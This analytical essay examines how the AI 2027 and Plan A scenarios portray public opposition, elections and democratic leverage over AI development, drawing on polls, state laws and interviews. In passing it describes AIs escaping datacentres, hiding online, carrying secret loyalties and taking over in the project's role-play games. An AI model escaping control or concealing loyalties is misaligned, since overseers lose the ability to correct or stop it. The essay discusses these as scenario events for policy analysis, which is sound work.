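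It is unclear whether the break-in changed public opinion. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC found widespread concern in polls two to three months later, but AI was already losing support before July.

### Whether opposition slowed anything

The measures that opponents obtained in 2025 and 2026 restrict quite different things:

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Local votes of November 2026 | Building datacentres in particular places | Datacentres already running, and sites elsewhere |
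| The California and New York laws | Secrecy about safety plans and incidents | The decision to train or use a model |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Possibly, how OpenAI tests its agents, if the state wins or settles | Other developers |
| Bills in Congress | Nothing unless they become law | Training and use of all models |

None of these requires a company to get permission before training a more capable model or using one internally. The two state laws come closest, because a developer that must report a dangerous result may think harder before continuing. But a company that reports the risk and continues anyway has not necessarily broken the law.

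Opposition to construction is the form of public disapproval most likely to have slowed AI development, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Hits The Ballot Box* quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who called public opposition a "binding constraint" on construction. Axios also thought that hostility could become a financial problem for AI companies if it kept cutting off their access to key resources. Yet the same newsletter cites projections that six American technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, will make capital investments of $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Investors would not expect spending to grow by about a quarter in a year if local opposition were stopping the whole industry.

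Judging by these sums, the real industry also does not seem short of money compared with the one in the story. The AI Futures Project forecast that all the AI computing equipment in use worldwide at the end of 2026 would have cost about $1 trillion and would draw 38 gigawatts of power. The $785 billion is not directly comparable, since it covers one year and includes buildings and equipment that have nothing to do with AI. Still, six companies are spending an amount equal to more than three-quarters of that $1 trillion in a single year.

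However, spending can rise while construction slows, because a company that has to move a project, wait for a permit or build its own power station pays more and gets the computing power later. The November votes are also too recent to have affected the spending totals for 2026.

The fourfold annual growth in computing power that the AI Futures Project used in its reply about tariffs allows a rough estimate of the delay. At that rate, a single loss of 20% of its computing power would set a developer back about two months. The delay would increase if opponents slowed the developer's growth for longer. If growth were threefold each year instead, the developer would have 9 times its original computing power after two years rather than 16 times, and would need about six more months to reach 16.

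These assumptions are generous about what town votes can achieve. A developer can also move chips from other work to its largest training run, or build in a country where the public has no vote on it. Still, a six-month delay would be substantial in *AI 2027*, where the committee decides humanity's future with a two-month lead at stake.

But a delay of this kind would mostly postpone the scenario's events. If OpenBrain reached Agent-4 in April 2028 instead of September 2027, the leak and the vote would also come later, with nearly the same few weeks between them. The delay would help the public only if people or their governments used the extra months before the leak to find out what the company was doing and to gain the power to stop it. California's reporting rule is a small step toward this, but the datacentre votes are not, because most of the people who cast them wanted lower electricity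 bills.

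## What the stories show about their authors' view of democratic power

In *AI 2027*, the public hates OpenBrain but cannot stop it. The AI Futures Project may have written the story this way for reasons other than a belief that democracies are weak. It may have been forecasting that the public will lose, or warning readers so that the public does not lose. Its members may believe that only insiders, such as officials, executives and researchers, can change what happens. The public's weakness may also be a by-product of writing a scenario that follows the most likely event at each step, since a public victory is seldom the most likely next event.

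These explanations can all be partly true. Someone can expect the public to lose, publish the forecast in the hope of being wrong, and address it to officials because they can act soonest. But each explanation would lead authors to write different things. Authors who wanted to warn the public would suggest ways to make it stronger, whereas authors who thought only insiders mattered would suggest steps insiders could take alone. If the method made the public weak in the story, the authors should give real people better odds when they discuss the future outside it.

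### What the likeliest story leaves out

The AI Futures Project's reply to Yitz, with its 30% chances of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, also illustrates the effect of its method. A writer who always chooses the likelier outcome leaves out all three shocks. If they are independent, the chances are:

| Shocks that happen | Chance of each particular combination | Number of combinations | Total chance |
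|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 1 | 34.3% |
| One | 14.7% | 3 | 44.1% |
| Two | 6.3% | 3 | 18.9% |
| All three | 2.7% | 1 | 2.7% |

A future without any of these shocks is more than twice as likely as any particular combination of them, which is why it becomes the story. But it probably won't happen, because there is a 66% chance of at least one shock. That figure assumes the shocks are independent, and they might not be, since a crash or a war could easily set off unrest. If they tended to occur together, the chance of at least one would be lower, and it would be only 30% if they always did.

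This is a fair excuse for leaving out months of riots or a general strike, but it is also evidence that the authors do not consider the public powerless. The AI Futures Project lists unrest, along with a war over Taiwan, among the shocks that make its median date for advanced AI later than its most likely date. The 30% is only an example, but someone who thought unrest could make no difference would not choose it.

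The excuse does not apply to the public anger that the story includes. The authors had to decide how much the Washington protest, the outcry over the leak and the support for talks with China would achieve, and in the race ending they mostly chose very little.

The method may have influenced those decisions too. Suppose the public has a 20% chance of getting its way on each of five independent occasions. A writer who always chooses the likelier result will have the public fail all five times, although the chance of at least one success is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A reader would conclude that the writer thought opposition was hopeless, when the writer might have expected it to succeed at least once.

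However, the method cannot explain everything the authors wrote about American institutions. They directly stated their beliefs when they noted that Congress and the courts could not stop OpenBrain, and when they judged the race ending more plausible.

### What the authors say about the public

The AI Futures Project has denied that *AI 2027* is a recommendation in disguise. In a footnote that the commenter S.K. quoted in an online debate about the scenario, it wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation to make a prophecy fulfil itself, and continued, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" The footnote is consistent with a story meant mainly as a forecast or mainly as a warning, but it rules out the idea that the group approves of a public that cannot interfere.

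The project's role-playing games come closer to a forecast. The project had run about 100 of them by July 2026, when Kokotajlo described them to Luisa Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the standard version, he said, "the public is very angry, but usually doesn't accomplish much".

The games are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The standard version starts a few months before AI research is automated and covers about a year, so players miss the earlier period, when opponents have more influence. Some of the games were research for *AI 2027*, so their resemblance to it is not surprising.

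It also matters who plays the public. Kokotajlo mentions people playing the AIs and talks about what presidents and chief executives do, but he does not say whether anyone plays the voters. If the organisers decide how the public behaves, they build its failure into the game. If one player decides, that person has to stand in for hundreds of millions of people who would be doing many different things at once. In both cases the games show what people who know about AI expect of the public, but they are weak evidence of what the public would do.

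Leaders in the games are less predictable. Kokotajlo said that presidents often let the situation become extreme and then completely reverse their position, typically after an incident such as an AI escaping from a datacentre. They then cooperate to shut AI down, but usually too late. In three or four games, this led to an international shutdown while an escaped AI hid on the internet. The players therefore think governments sometimes stop racing, but they expect a frightening event to move a president more than months of public anger would.

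Kokotajlo has also become slightly more hopeful about the real government. In *AI 2027* the leading company wins over the White House. He told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration had been more willing to act against AI companies than he had expected, and that the public and some members of Congress were taking the danger more seriously. He still thought events were broadly following the scenario.

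Kokotajlo's clearest account of what an informed public can do comes from his argument for openness. If OpenAI announced that its models would try to persuade users to vote for the company's favourite candidate, he argues, people would stop using ChatGPT or at least be on their guard. If the company did this secretly, only a few conspiracy theorists would suspect it, and it might change votes. He therefore seems to think that much of the public's weakness comes from ignorance, which laws could reduce. This supports the idea that *AI 2027* is a warning, because his remedy would make ordinary people stronger.

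But his example mostly shows the power of customers. They can punish a company for what it does to them by leaving, but OpenBrain keeps its dangerous models to itself. If it had published everything about Agent-4, outsiders would have known what to demand, but they would still have needed someone with the authority to stop the company.

Most of the AI Futures Project's practical advice is for people with special skills or positions. In the summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, the section on what listeners can do suggests that engineers build devices for checking what a datacentre is doing, and that people in policy work on chip tracking and limits on research computing. It suggests nothing for people whose only connection with AI policy is their vote. The project has also gone directly to legislators, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

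The authors have also sought a mass audience. Within weeks of publication, almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website, and Kokotajlo had appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Someone who thought only insiders mattered would have less reason to do this, though insiders listen to popular podcasts too. In January 2026 the project invited readers to predict how AI would progress that year. One of the four subjects was public opinion, which the project's 2025 background forecasts had left out.

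### Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's recommended scenario, an election comes at a much better moment for voters. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario year by year. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and the datacentres under construction cost twice the American military budget. In 2029 the President declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes a joint system of controls to China, which accepts.

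In *AI 2027* the decisive vote comes a year before a presidential election, while in Plan A the election comes first. This is largely because Plan A has a later timeline. Without the deal, AI research would be fully automated in 2030, three years later than in *AI 2027*. Giving voters this chance therefore did not require the authors to change their minds about democracy. Kokotajlo thinks things will probably go faster than in Plan A, in which case the election might again come too late.

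*Plan A* also assumes that the election goes well. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that in the scenario America "makes only good choices" while every other country behaves as it naturally would. The project worked hard to show why China would accept the deal, but it did not have to show why Americans would elect a president who offers one, or why that president would resist the companies and officials who win the argument in *AI 2027*.

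Kokotajlo defended this approach on Lawfare's podcast after the host, Kevin Frazier, joked that it would be nice if everyone could assume their policy ideas would come to fruition. Kokotajlo said the story was a way to present and test recommendations, because many ambitious plans fall apart when somebody works out in detail how to carry them out. This is a good way to test whether inspectors could find hidden chips, but Plan A does not apply it to American politics.

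Outside the story, the authors are much less optimistic. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of something like Plan A at 3–15%, slightly below the 5–20% that Kokotajlo's interviewers gave. They put the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25–50%, higher than for any other plan. This is the strongest evidence that they expect the public to lose, since they also expect people to be very worried about AI. Even so, most of them leave at least half of the probability for outcomes other than a race, including domestic regulation that gains some time.

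Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that large parts of the public would probably want Plan S, an indefinite shutdown, rather than Plan A. He prefers Plan A because he thinks a shutdown agreement would eventually collapse and companies would race again. He also worries that secret projects would catch up while everyone else was paused, and that people would lose the benefits of AI. He said he might change his mind if a shutdown turned out to be easier to agree on and more stable.

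The authors therefore seem to see public opinion as a source of pressure. In their account, public debate gets politicians to consider drastic options, and specialists work out which one would be safe. Legislatures often work like this, and few voters could design a system for inspecting datacentres. But people who wanted AI stopped might feel cheated by a deal under which machines take most of their jobs within a decade. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that Americans will split over the plan's limits on robots, with Democrats wanting strict limits to protect jobs and Republicans wanting looser ones to create wealth.

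One of the scenario's two answers to such discontent is a citizens' dividend, which in the version Hamamoto describes starts at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032. Foreigners get far less, which the authors call a concession to political reality. So they consider what voters would tolerate, at least when deciding how to share out money.

The other is a new kind of adviser. Alexander says AI forecasting tools would give America the political will to use its new wealth and technology well. Voters, politicians and journalists would consult them about what each policy would probably do. Trustworthy AIs could then argue convincingly that the policies they recommend would work and that the alternatives would end badly.

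These tools come too late to explain the 2029 deal. According to the same review, companies in the story don't come under pressure to train truth-seeking AIs until 2033, and researchers don't have reliable lie detectors for AI until 2037. For several years, voters would have to take advice from systems whose honesty nobody could fully check. Safer-4's secret instructions in *AI 2027* show the danger. Plan A reduces this risk by making companies publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can look for hidden loyalties.

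A reliable forecast would also leave many political disputes unsettled. Two voters can agree that a policy will double the size of the economy and eliminate their jobs, and still disagree about whether they want it.

Plan A doesn't address whether later elections could undo the deal, although two more presidential elections take place before 2037. The project's own games suggest that this is a risk. In one game that started from a Plan A agreement, the players restricted computing power but did not open up research, and after a few years they had learned little about alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thought something like this had happened in about two of roughly ten such games.

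By 2040 voters have less to decide. Alexander writes that AIs, by then fully aligned, get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader can use them in a coup. Elected politicians still make everyday policy. But according to Hamamoto, people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment that they could not shut the AIs down. The authors trust voters to choose a government, but in their best future voters can no longer reverse the handover to AIs.

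### Resignation and the choice of audience

The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, repeats a common complaint that *AI 2027* did not tell readers what to do. In the ending its authors thought more likely, everyone dies, and in the other, a last-minute change of course happens to work. A reader who takes the story as a forecast may decide that protesting is pointless, which would make the forecast slightly more likely to come true. Nobody seems to have measured whether the story has this effect. Alexander says he has been "kind of in despair" for a year or two and that Plan A feels like the best hope of doing something good.

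Plan A is the project's main answer to this complaint. Kokotajlo, quoted by thezvi, defends it by saying that it is good to recommend what would actually help, even to an audience that will probably not listen. Alexander suggests that when a politician proposes a datacentre ban or a retraining programme, voters can ask whether that politician's idea of the future is as good as Plan A, and demand something better if it is not.

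An interview with Vice President JD Vance gives some evidence of how the first scenario affected a powerful reader. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). He later interviewed Vance, who said he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

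A critic arguing with S.K. took this as proof that the scenario had failed as a warning. The critic thought that people outside the AI safety community read it as a thriller about beating China, and that the authors ask for too little when they suggest that officials at an AI company should listen more to the safety staff. Someone else in the debate replied that Washington had seen China as its main rival for more than a decade, and that getting a Vice President to treat a pause as conceivable was a great success.

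Vance could have feared losing to China without reading *AI 2027*, as the reply points out. But the critic is right that the story did not rid him of that fear, even though the fear helps to kill almost everyone in the race ending. Vance gave Douthat much the same reason for doubt that the fictional officials give for continuing.

The complaint about company officials is only partly fair. The slowdown ending depends on two committee votes, but Plan A proposes much more, including inspections and the publication of almost all AI research, though its proposals are still mainly for governments. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* wondered who such scenarios are for, since much of their content is too strange to persuade people occupied with ordinary politics.

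Other critics think the authors understate how much AI will disrupt politics. The election forecaster Nate Silver holds this view of AI in general. When he discussed *AI 2027* on his podcast, the strongest criticism was about manipulation, and Silver argued that people can often tell when somebody is trying to manipulate them. The AI Futures Project replied, as in its appendix on superpersuasion, that its overall forecast does not depend on AI being good at manipulation.

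The critic in the LessWrong debate with S.K. similarly objected that a society that lost most of its white-collar jobs would not carry on as it does in the story. S.K. answered that only four months pass between the July release and the committee's decision, too little time for widespread disorder, and that a government could calm protesters by nationalising OpenBrain and paying everyone an income. The timing is a good defence of the October scenes, but it does not explain why so little disorder follows in 2028, when many more people lose their jobs.

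Readers of Plan A raised the same problem in other forms. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that if AI dominated an election, the candidate with the simplest answer would win, and that the simplest answer was for the government to take over the AI companies. No government in the scenario's plans simply does that. A reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled that only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, and asked which president could make this deal. Thezvi replied to such doubts that politics changes suddenly once the reasons are strong enough. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted that Donald Trump's government would soon send out trillions of dollars in pandemic relief.

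If policy can change that quickly, it helps to have a demand ready. Vitalik Buterin suggested that people who disagree about AI agree in advance on signs of serious trouble, such as unemployment above 25%, and promise to become much more open to a pause if enough of them appear. Thezvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep the promise, since people have ignored earlier red lines.

The essay *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that voters' real choice will come in the primaries, because by the general election every candidate will talk cautiously about AI. It says campaigners have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates whose caution is sincere. No such candidate appears in the primaries in *AI 2027*.
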